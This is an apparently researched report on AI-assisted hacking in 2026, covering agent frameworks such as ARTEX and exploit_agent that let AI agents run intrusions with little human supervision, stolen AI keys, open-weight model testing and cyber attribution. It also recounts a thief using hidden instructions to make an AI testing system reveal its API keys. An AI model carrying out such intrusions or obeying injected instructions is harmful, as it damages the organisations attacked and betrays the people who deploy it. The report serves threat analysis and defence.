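In all four cases, AI agents carried out steps of an intrusion while people kept the decisions they cared about most, which is the core of GTG-1002's method. Some of the newer groups gave their agents more freedom. GTG-1002's framework stopped for approval before it used an exploit, while Anthropic places the thieves and the activist among those whose agents ran for hours or days with little supervision. The Russian spies kept closer control, perhaps because a mistake could have lost them access to a ministry, whereas a thief who loses one victim can move on to the next.

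Anthropic's statement is therefore true of the operations it investigated, but they are too few and too selective to support a claim about "every class". Anthropic picked them as its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. They include only one activist. Anthropic's claim that such campaigns would once have needed a team is a judgment by experienced investigators, since nobody has seen what the activist could do without Claude.

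The groups could all have arrived at the same method independently, because the same commercial agent was on sale to all of them. Anthropic found no connection between the cases. Some groups wrote their own frameworks, while others, including the activist, used public ones such as PentAGI.

A broader sample suggests that this kind of hacking was still uncommon in early 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. A user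 could therefore score highly even if the attack failed.

Most of these 832 people used AI to prepare, and about 69% used it to help build tools, usually malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which was a central part of GTG-1002's operation. Spies, thieves and activists had all used the method, but it was not how any large group of them normally worked.

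It was becoming more common, however. The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. But the kind of help people asked for also changed. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network became 8.9% more frequent and those for building tools became 12% less frequent, as one would expect if more people were using the model in live intrusions.

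The 54 users who had AI move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The score already counts the model's contribution, so a user who lets the model work inside a victim's network will tend to score higher for that reason alone. A more informative case is GTG-1002, which scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in having software that let Claude link one technique to the next.

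The study's main limitation is that Anthropic can see only its own users, not a security service that runs an open-weight model. The study also covers only accounts that the company caught and could describe in enough detail, so the 6.5% is not an estimate for hackers in general. The published results group accounts by risk rather than by motive, so they can't show whether spies or thieves were quicker to start using AI in live networks.

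### Google's findings, May to November

Google sees a different set of attackers through its Gemini model and Mandiant's breach investigations. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password get around two-factor authentication, the second login check, in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. Google told the vendor and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

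Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The code contained long, textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. These are strong evidence that AI wrote the code, but not that it found the flaw. Google based that conclusion on the type of flaw, a mistaken exception that the developer had built into the program's logic. Ordinary scanning tools tend to miss this kind of mistake. A language model can notice it by reading the code, but a skilled person could have as well.

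State hackers were trying to do the same. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Chinese hackers asked it to look for flaws in routers. Google caught criminals with the finished zero-day, but a state that had developed one would have had good reason to use it sparingly. The case therefore doesn't show that criminals were ahead.

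Google next reported an advance in speed. In September it described a thief, apparently working for money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a set of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents searched for and collected thousands of other organisations' credentials and handled errors without help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

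The planning, building and theft took less than six hours in all. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, that count began after the first break-in, so it excludes the time the thief needed to get into the cloud. It does include building the framework, which had been the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. Google also caught a Chinese espionage group trying to design an automated attack framework with Gemini, but shut down the group's accounts before it finished building the framework.

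Google said in the same September report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. It changed its position on 16 November, after finding a server that an attacker had left exposed. The server ran a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several AI models. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and launched it.

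The reports differ on what was new. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), saying it was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in.

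Vanderlee's version is safer, because somebody still had to install exploit_agent, supply access to the models and decide which software to study. A note on the server described exploit_agent as a pilot. The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords and planting webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a website's server. The stolen data is evidence that the operator had victims, but not that the AI had broken into all of them. Anthropic had also described a Russian-speaking thief, GTG-50020, whose agents had attacked live websites without supervision some months earlier. Those agents tried standard attacks, while exploit_agent started from a patch and wrote its own.

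Nobody knows whether exploit_agent's operator was a criminal or a spy. Google did not name a group or a state. The comments on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. One script removed webshells that other attackers had left, much as Adylkuzz shut out its rivals in 2017. Removing them suits someone who wants to make money from a machine, but a spy may also prefer not to share a victim with a thief who might attract attention. French news sites would also interest Russian intelligence, but entertainment sites are harder to explain that way. Crime is therefore perhaps the more likely motive, though there is little evidence for either.

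Turning a patch into an exploit used to take skills that few people had. The first known criminal campaign with EternalBlue began weeks after Microsoft's patch, and only after the Shadow Brokers had released a working exploit. In August 2026, attackers used two zero-days in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. According to Riley, security researchers had working AI-written exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Three days later, an attacker who is believed to have used AI in the same way began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attacker gained control of the whole network within minutes.

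Not every AI-written exploit works. Otto reports that after the developers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them did not work. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that the attack frameworks now in use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave many traces. An unsupervised agent that tries everything is easier to notice than a patient person, which may be one reason the most careful spies are less visible in these reports.

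### What still separates states from criminals

Anthropic concluded that states and criminals now differ mainly in intent, because AI gives both the same capabilities. The four cases support much of this conclusion, but more strongly for some kinds of difference than for others.

The choice of targets still distinguishes spies from most thieves. GTG-20006 repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, even when it had to reach them through a hotel's Wi-Fi. The ShinyHunters affiliates attacked anyone who had left a key in an app. But the activist chose targets as deliberately as a spy would, and GTG-20006 also took more than 300,000 identity records from a technology authority in North Africa, which on its own could look like ordinary criminal theft.

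States also remain more patient. UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, kept its access to some North American research networks for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that states keep an "edge" in long, targeted operations. Agents reduce the work of waiting. GTG-20006, for example, had scheduled programs that renewed stolen login tokens and collected new files without anyone present. Thieves could run the same programs, but they mostly have no reason to wait, because extortionists earn nothing until they contact their victims.

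Custom tools have become a much weaker sign that a state is behind an intrusion. GTG-20006 had its own malware, phishing platform and console for managing stolen accounts, and used AI to help maintain them all. But the activist also built custom software, the students in Changsha searched for zero-days, and the criminals in Google's May report had a zero-day. The most advanced tool in any of the four cases was probably DarkSword, the iPhone exploit chain that GTG-20006 used. No one has reported that the activist or the ShinyHunters affiliates had anything comparable. But GTG-20006 had obtained DarkSword from others, and Chinese thieves had already used a similar kit, Coruna.

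The groups differ most clearly in what they do with stolen data. The Russian spies studied a drone's design, the thieves demanded money, and the activist published people's names. Investigators usually learn this late, if at all, because a copied database looks the same whoever has it. Anthropic could see it early in these cases only because the attackers also used Claude to process what they had taken. Even with that visibility, Anthropic could not determine what GTG-10007 did with its data. It watched the group collect student records, citizens' addresses and a private stock of exploits, but has not reported that anyone bought or published them or demanded a ransom.

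## Public attack frameworks, stolen AI accounts and open-weight models in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, an attacker apparently seeking money used ARTEX, a free AI attack framework, against South Korean banks. Chinese state hackers also used ARTEX that autumn, against cloud customers and foreign ministries. Nobody has reported any contact between the bank attacker and the state hackers, and neither needed the other, because anyone could download ARTEX, connect it to a language model and choose a target.

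An attack framework needs an AI model to work. Criminals and spies are equally able to pay for an account with an AI company, steal one, or download an open-weight model.

### ARTEX and its users

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an AI attack framework, on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The user supplies a target and an AI model, and ARTEX sets up a team of agents that share the work, from reconnaissance to data theft. The FBI says the tool can complete an intrusion in a few hours, according to Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*.

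Malicious use had begun by August, a few weeks after the release. One user was Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been active since 2021. In October the group used stolen credentials for a backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Customers had already given that service access to their Microsoft 365 accounts, so the credentials could give the group access to many organisations at once.

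Storm-0940's agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, targeting more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's part of a shared cloud service). Most of the targeting failed, but Microsoft found that the group had gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them.

The rate of sign-in attempts is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary password-guessing programs are also fast. The three hours are stronger evidence, because an intruder normally needs time to understand a victim's accounts and decide what to try next. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator*, which uses the security company's own data from the ConnectWise attack, reports scripted tools steered by a human operator. Huntress considers this consistent with Microsoft's account. Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940 because server addresses published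 by ConnectWise matched addresses from Microsoft's own investigations.

CrowdStrike found a second China-based group, Vapor Panda, using ARTEX for espionage in October. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries on several continents. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a figure of 140 compromised targets in 11 days in its headline, while *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports confirmed activity after the initial break-in at only nine. The larger figure may include any unauthorised access, however brief. The smaller figure is a safer measure of serious intrusions because the attackers got far enough to plant malware at those nine targets.

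The best evidence of criminal use comes from South Korea. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacks affected at least five lenders and exposed customers' personal information. CrowdStrike examined the attacker's servers and records of sessions with AI coding tools, and found personal details that may belong to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, according to *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (The Straits Times, 2026). CrowdStrike thinks the attacker may have wanted money, but in October the police were still trying to find out whether one person or an organised group was responsible. The motive is less certain than the use of ARTEX, because bank records can also help a spy service.

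| | Storm-0940 | Vapor Panda | South Korean bank attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely purpose | Espionage for China | Espionage for China | Money |
| Targets | More than 2,250 cloud tenants | More than 200 organisations | At least nine banks |
| Known results | Lasting access at "many" organisations | Malware at nine organisations | Customer data exposed, at least five lenders affected |
| Models | Not reported | DeepSeek and another commercial model | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 |

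All three used the same framework from GitHub, and two of them used a DeepSeek model. With older malware, that much overlap might have hinted at a common supplier, but anyone could download this framework.

### After ARTEX left GitHub

On 8 October, after the bank attacks became news, Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub. The developer denied any connection with the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and promised to release no more public versions. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, other users had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation, which they could change and republish. 404 Media found several people distributing ARTEX, one of whom is quoted in the title of its report, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026).

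The security company Intezer tried to measure how far ARTEX had spread. An ARTEX user controls the agents through a web page, or console, on the user's own server. Every version of the console, including the translation and the renamed copies, shows the same small icon in a browser tab. Intezer searched records of the public internet for that icon and found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the original was taken down.

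The developer's removal of the original clearly failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but it probably did not cause the growth either. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, and 831 had appeared by 8 October, so most of them probably date from September and the first week of October. Use was therefore already rising fast before the developer acted. The bank attacks then put ARTEX in newspapers around the world, and many people must have first heard of it that week. New consoles reached 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal, but they might have done so even if the original had stayed online.

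The number of attackers using ARTEX may be lower or higher than the number of consoles Intezer found. Security researchers also run ARTEX to study it, and professional testers run it against clients who have hired them. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a user who moved to another server counts twice, and one attacker can run several consoles at once. But the search missed anyone who kept the console off the public internet, as a careful spy would. Half the consoles stayed online for eight days or less, which suggests that many people tried ARTEX and lost interest. Still, 1,458 lasted 30 days or more, and about 4,200 were online in the last week of the count.

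TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes an earlier search that found more than 1,400 consoles. At least a tenth were running alongside other malicious tools. That subset is closer to a count of attackers, but a professional tester may keep the same tools together on one server. The consoles also don't show where their users are. About 80% had a Chinese interface and 19% an English one, but people don't necessarily speak the language of the version they installed.

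### Other frameworks, and Cobalt Strike before them

ARTEX was the newest framework of its kind, but within months it was also the most widely installed. Attackers already had similar tools, such as CyberStrikeAI, which divides an intrusion among 44 agents and writes up the results in a standard report. In October 2026 somebody used CyberStrikeAI to probe at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and to produce fake login pages in Japanese, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). TrendAI, the security company that found the attacker's server, concluded that AI had given attackers more workers, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". It did not identify the operator or the model.

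*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-linked hackers have used both CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. In November the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI because of the abuse. Independent copies remained available, as they had with ARTEX, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

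Less is publicly known about other frameworks. The activist who attacked European parties used PentAGI, and the Chinese group APT31 experimented with HexStrike. Google has seen attackers use Cairn, which is one of the frameworks CISA warns about. Google sees both state groups and criminals adopting this kind of software, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

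Cobalt Strike, a tool made for security testers, had already spread to criminals and spies. Raphael Mudge, an American programmer, released it in 2012 to help testers imitate a real intruder. It lets the user control computers after a break-in and move on to others. Its owner, now called Fortra, sells licences and checks its customers, but both groups used pirated copies for years. Conti used it in ransomware attacks, and Russia's SVR used it after entering American networks through the software company SolarWinds in 2020. Because such different groups used it, investigators who found it on a network learned little about who had broken in.

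Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, had a reason to fight piracy. Microsoft and Fortra obtained a US court order against pirated copies in 2023, and a week of coordinated police action in June 2024 took 593 internet addresses offline. ARTEX's developer had given the code away, so users did not need a pirated copy and there was no customer list to check. A Cobalt Strike user also has to know what to do next inside a victim's network, whereas ARTEX leaves much of that decision to the model.

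### The FBI and CISA warnings

The FBI first warned about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, listing targets in government, healthcare, telecommunications, law, defence, finance and the semiconductor industry. On 5 December it published a warning about AI attack frameworks in general and added law enforcement to the list. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) quotes the FBI as calling ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, though the FBI says people still direct these attacks.

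CISA's alert, published the same week, names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The agency had responded to incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. It calls these incidents "numerous" but gives no count and does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The FBI's December warning gives no number either, so neither agency has shown how common the attacks are or what damage they have done.

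### Stolen AI keys and accounts

Running dozens of agents costs money, and a company that hosts a model can watch what they do. An attacker can reduce both problems by stealing an API key, a long password that lets software use somebody's AI account. Anthropic describes such a key as loot, computing power and cover. The thief can sell it, the owner pays for whatever the thief runs on it, and the AI company records the activity under the owner's account.

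A stolen key hides who is sending requests to a model, but the company that runs the model can still see the requests, which is how Anthropic found these cases. A stolen key is also harder for the company to deal with than a criminal's own account, because cancelling the key may shut down the product of an innocent business that depends on it.

Many owners accidentally expose their keys in published phone apps, websites or code. Thieves search for these keys in bulk and sell them through brokers. Some buyers run sites that resell cheap access to well-known models, switching to another stolen key whenever one stops working. Other thieves use the keys for their own attacks. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used a key stolen from one victim to run attacks for about three weeks, and GTG-50029, the activist, worked for a month using only stolen keys.

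GTG-50021, a group that speaks Russian and Ukrainian, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers, so customers could unknowingly supply the accounts for another reseller's service. A criminal or spy who bought from such a reseller would run the same risk as any other customer.

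GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking thief whose agents attacked live websites, began with hotel booking and payment companies. The thief took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The thief then turned to the AI industry, using hidden instructions to make one AI supplier's automated software-testing system reveal the keys it held, including working keys for several AI companies. The thief then continued to attack that supplier and others at the supplier's expense.

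Next, GTG-50020 tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, aiming to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The thief tried more than a dozen ways in, and all of them failed. The stolen keys already provided cheap computing power, so the thief evidently expected a better model to be worth more. The attempt also suggests that the most capable models have become targets for theft, as exploits have been for years.

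Other intruders steal computing power without a key. In a case Google investigated, the attacker entered a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more graphics processors to run unauthorised AI work, according to SecurityBrief. One of the attackers TrendAI found in Japan also looked for cheap AI capacity during a 24-day campaign in August and September 2026.

Most documented thefts of AI access are by criminals, but state services can use stolen access too. Russia's APT28 probably used stolen credentials in 2025 to reach the model that wrote commands for its PROMPTSTEAL malware. How APT28 got those credentials is unknown. A state service could buy AI keys from the brokers who supply resellers, much as the SVR may have bought a login from people who ran password-stealing malware, but nobody has yet published evidence of a state service buying AI keys this way.

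### How closed and open-weight models compare

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has no AI company watching and no account to lose. Whether this makes it the better choice depends on how much worse the model is at hacking than a closed model. The best public comparison is from July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results.

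In one test, the models had to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earned credit for partial progress, and the highest level was to make the browser run code chosen by the attacker. The other test was a simulated company network with weak defences, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

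| | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws on which the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was furthest behind at writing difficult exploits. It scored 32% overall on the V8 test, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, but never achieved the result an attacker would most want. It did better in the simulated network, because an intruder there can get a long way with passwords and known weaknesses. Most of the attackers in Anthropic's and CISA's reports were breaking into networks of this kind.

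With only one complete attack in ten tries, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The average step reached is a steadier measure. But even a 10% success rate could be enough for a thief, who would have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one of ten similar companies if the attempts were independent. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry gains much less from a model that usually fails, so the gap between closed and open-weight models matters more to spies than to most thieves.

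The comparison also overstates the gap for an ordinary attacker. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, but a real user of those models faces refusals and may lose the account. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However, a simulated network with weak defences is an easier target than a well-run company with people watching for intruders.

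Open-weight models are also expensive to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so running it takes a group of expensive servers. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require technical skill and computing resources. A state service can afford the servers more easily than a criminal working alone, and has more to lose if an American company sees its requests. Open-weight models may therefore suit spies better than criminals, even though the models' lower success rate is a bigger handicap for spies.

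DeepSeek's appearance in both the Vapor Panda and the South Korean cases suggests that some attackers had already moved away from American models. They may not have run the model themselves, because DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers, where it could in principle see customers' requests.

Results like these go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on another simulated attack on a company. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had barely begun to solve it. By early 2026 the best public model completed more than half of it, and a full attempt cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

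Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap between closed and open-weight models is real but narrowing. The July test is good evidence of the gap but weaker evidence that it is narrowing. The rise from 24% to 32% on the V8 test shows that open-weight models were improving, but closed models were improving too. Even if the gap stayed the same size, open-weight models would in time reach the level that closed models had in July.

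### Distillation

Developers can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone having to steal its weights. If the developer publishes the new model, anyone can use those abilities without supervision.

AI companies regard unauthorised distillation as theft. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes both hackers who misuse Google's models and companies "stealing" them. The only case of misuse Anthropic reported with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was distillation.

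Developers often use this technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over training on a competitor's outputs, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. "Stealing" is a strong word for this if the developer paid for the answers and copied no weights, but the complaint has more merit if the developer used false accounts or stolen keys.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped open-weight models improve at hacking. Test scores cannot show this, because a model that learned to hack from Claude's answers could score the same as one that learned from other data. Better evidence would be the developers' training records, or the American companies' logs of who asked their models for what.

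## Working out who is behind an attack, from shared malware to AI agents

Traces of ARTEX on a network show how an intruder worked but very little about who the intruder was, because both state hackers and an apparent thief have used it. Commodity malware caused the same problem years earlier, and investigators coped by relying more on other kinds of evidence.

### From a log file to a named suspect

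*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts investigate how the attackers got in. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what the attackers were doing and what kind of group could have done it. Senior analysts and officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because a log can show which flaw an intruder used but not who employed them.

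Code is often the first evidence of who is behind an attack. Programmers reuse what they have written, so two attacks by the same people may contain the same component. A shared component is much stronger evidence when it is rare than when anyone can download it. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared components with a spying program called Duqu. Few people had access to that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both programs.

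Attackers also reuse infrastructure, such as servers and domain names, to save money and effort. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented server may find the customer's registration details, but if the server was hijacked, they may find only another victim.

Working habits are weaker evidence. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' control systems went quiet overnight, at weekends and at lunchtime in Shanghai. Such patterns are easy to fake, so investigators mostly use them to support a case they already have. Language can also be faked. A spying program called Careto contained Spanish slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to know, but a careful forger could have looked it up. Mistakes are often more useful. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once revealed his real internet address by forgetting to switch on the anonymity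 service Tor before he joined a chat that the FBI was monitoring.

The choice of targets helps investigators infer motive, since a thief is more likely to want card numbers and a spy diplomatic files. Payments can connect a hacker to a client, as they connected Peter Williams to the exploit broker Operation Zero.

Intelligence agencies can use sources that security companies don't have. In 1998 US officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a large theft of data from military and research networks. Investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, informants and overhead photographs, which they checked for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. They attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, because no one else has access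 to so many sources.

A company can sometimes learn a lot about who is behind an attack from public material. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher used registration records to trace a hacker's online name, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had posted a photo album with a folder named "office", and details in the pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

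Analysts finish by comparing the possible explanations and stating how sure they are. Intelligence agencies use set phrases such as "very likely" for the probability that a conclusion is true, and often add a confidence level for the quality of the evidence. Before analysts state their conclusion, a second team should look for flaws in their reasoning, because investigators tend to find the culprit they expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without evidence, that Iran ordered it.

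### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers soon found that its code resembled code used by several groups, including Chinese spies and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) treated these similarities only as leads and warned that such an odd mixture might be a false flag.

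The most convincing clue implicated Lazarus. Microsoft's software for building Windows programs adds a hidden list, called a Rich header, of the tools used to build each program. According to Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, the file-erasing part of Olympic Destroyer had exactly the same Rich header as malware from BlueNoroff, which Kaspersky considers part of Lazarus.

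Kaspersky's researchers then checked the header against the rest of the program. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, a product of the late 1990s, but the program contained start-up code from the 2010 version and referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Somebody must have copied the header from a North Korean sample.

The researchers also found a copy of the malware uploaded from France to a scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers built it less than two hours after they struck hotels in Pyeongchang. Its header was genuine, so the attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

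This discredited the North Korean clue but did not identify the forger. In March 2018 Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attribution an open question, but noted that the attackers had chosen the same hosting company and privacy service as Sofacy, another name for Russia's APT28. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* quoted Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk as saying that attribution was "getting impossible".

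In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Sandworm officers and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The U.S. Department of Justice suggested that the motive was a ban on Russia's athletes competing under their own flag at those Games because of a doping scandal. It also thanked the authorities of South Korea and New Zealand, Britain's intelligence services, and companies including Google and Cisco for their help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blamed the same Russian unit "with high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. The charges remain unproven. If they are right, the clue about the hosting company led to the right agency but the wrong unit, since APT28 and Sandworm both belong to the GRU.

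Kamluk's pessimism went too far, at least for governments that have years to investigate and allies to ask. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. But nobody can count the false flags that worked, and this one failed partly because the forgers did not make the header match the program. AI agents could help a forger find such contradictions. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware until security products stopped detecting it, and a similar process could test whether a planted clue fits the rest of the evidence.

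### Turla and the Iranian tools

In 2017 and 2018 the NCSC published warnings about two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that the Russian group Turla was using. Turla had not written them. The NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), produced with the US National Security Agency, concluded that the tools were "very likely" Iranian and that the people behind them were "almost certainly" unaware that Turla had them.

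The order of events showed that Turla had stolen the tool. On some victims' computers, someone had installed it from an internet address that researchers associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers had later connected to the same copy. Turla could not have controlled that copy without the Iranians' encryption keys. It had broken into an Iranian group's systems and taken lists of victims, passwords and the code it needed to build the tools itself.

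Turla and the Iranian group were probably not cooperating. Turla scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries to look for an Iranian backdoor, whereas a partner could have asked where the backdoors were.

Turla may have wanted only the access, and the NCSC does not claim that Turla set out to frame Iran. But an investigator who considered only who wrote the tools would have blamed Iran for Russian spying. The NCSC avoided this error because it could compare evidence from many victims and several partners, whereas a company with one infected server might have seen only an Iranian tool.

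### What sophistication is worth as evidence

Otto (2026) explains in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that investigators have long associated sophisticated attacks with states and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Whether Anthropic is right depends on how often criminals' attacks look as sophisticated as those of states.

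An invented example makes the point clearer. Suppose states carry out 20% of a certain kind of attack and criminals the other 80%. Suppose also that 60% of the state attacks are sophisticated, but only 5% of the criminal ones. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a state is behind a sophisticated attack:

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 75%

1,000 attacks would include 120 sophisticated ones by states and 40 by criminals. If AI raises the sophisticated share of criminal attacks from 5% to 40% and state attacks stay the same, the criminals' 40 sophisticated attacks become 320. The probability that a sophisticated attack came from a state then falls to 120 out of 440, or 27%.

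| Share of criminal attacks that are sophisticated | Probability that a state is behind a sophisticated attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 20% |

Sophistication loses much of its value as a clue while most criminal attacks are still unsophisticated. Once 15% of criminal attacks are sophisticated, a sophisticated attack is as likely to come from a criminal as from a state. At 60%, the clue no longer changes the investigator's initial estimate of a 20% chance that a state is responsible.

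Nobody has measured the real percentages. Few of the banned users in Anthropic's study had let AI move through a victim's network by March 2026, but ARTEX and similar frameworks have probably made this more common since. Anthropic's statement therefore seems right about things that AI can easily supply, such as custom malware and attacks on many targets at once, but too broad about sophistication in general. Stuxnet's developers needed obscure details of Iran's centrifuges. They also needed the same kind of centrifuge to test the malware on, as Rid and Buchanan point out, and a language model can't supply that equipment.

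Other evidence can also make up for the loss. Suppose that half of state attacks, but only 5% of criminal ones, hit a victim that holds something an intelligence service would want. Learning that this victim does raises the 27% to 79%, provided that this clue is independent of sophistication. Investigators can still attribute such an attack, but they have to learn more about the victim first.

The use of AI alone does not help identify an attacker. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, evidence that an attacker used AI doesn't make any one suspect more likely than another.

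### Can code still reveal its author?

Programmers have habits, as writers do. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained software on entries to a programming contest to recognize each person by their layout, word choice and the way they structured their instructions. Given further entries, the software picked the right author out of 1,600 candidates 94% of the time.

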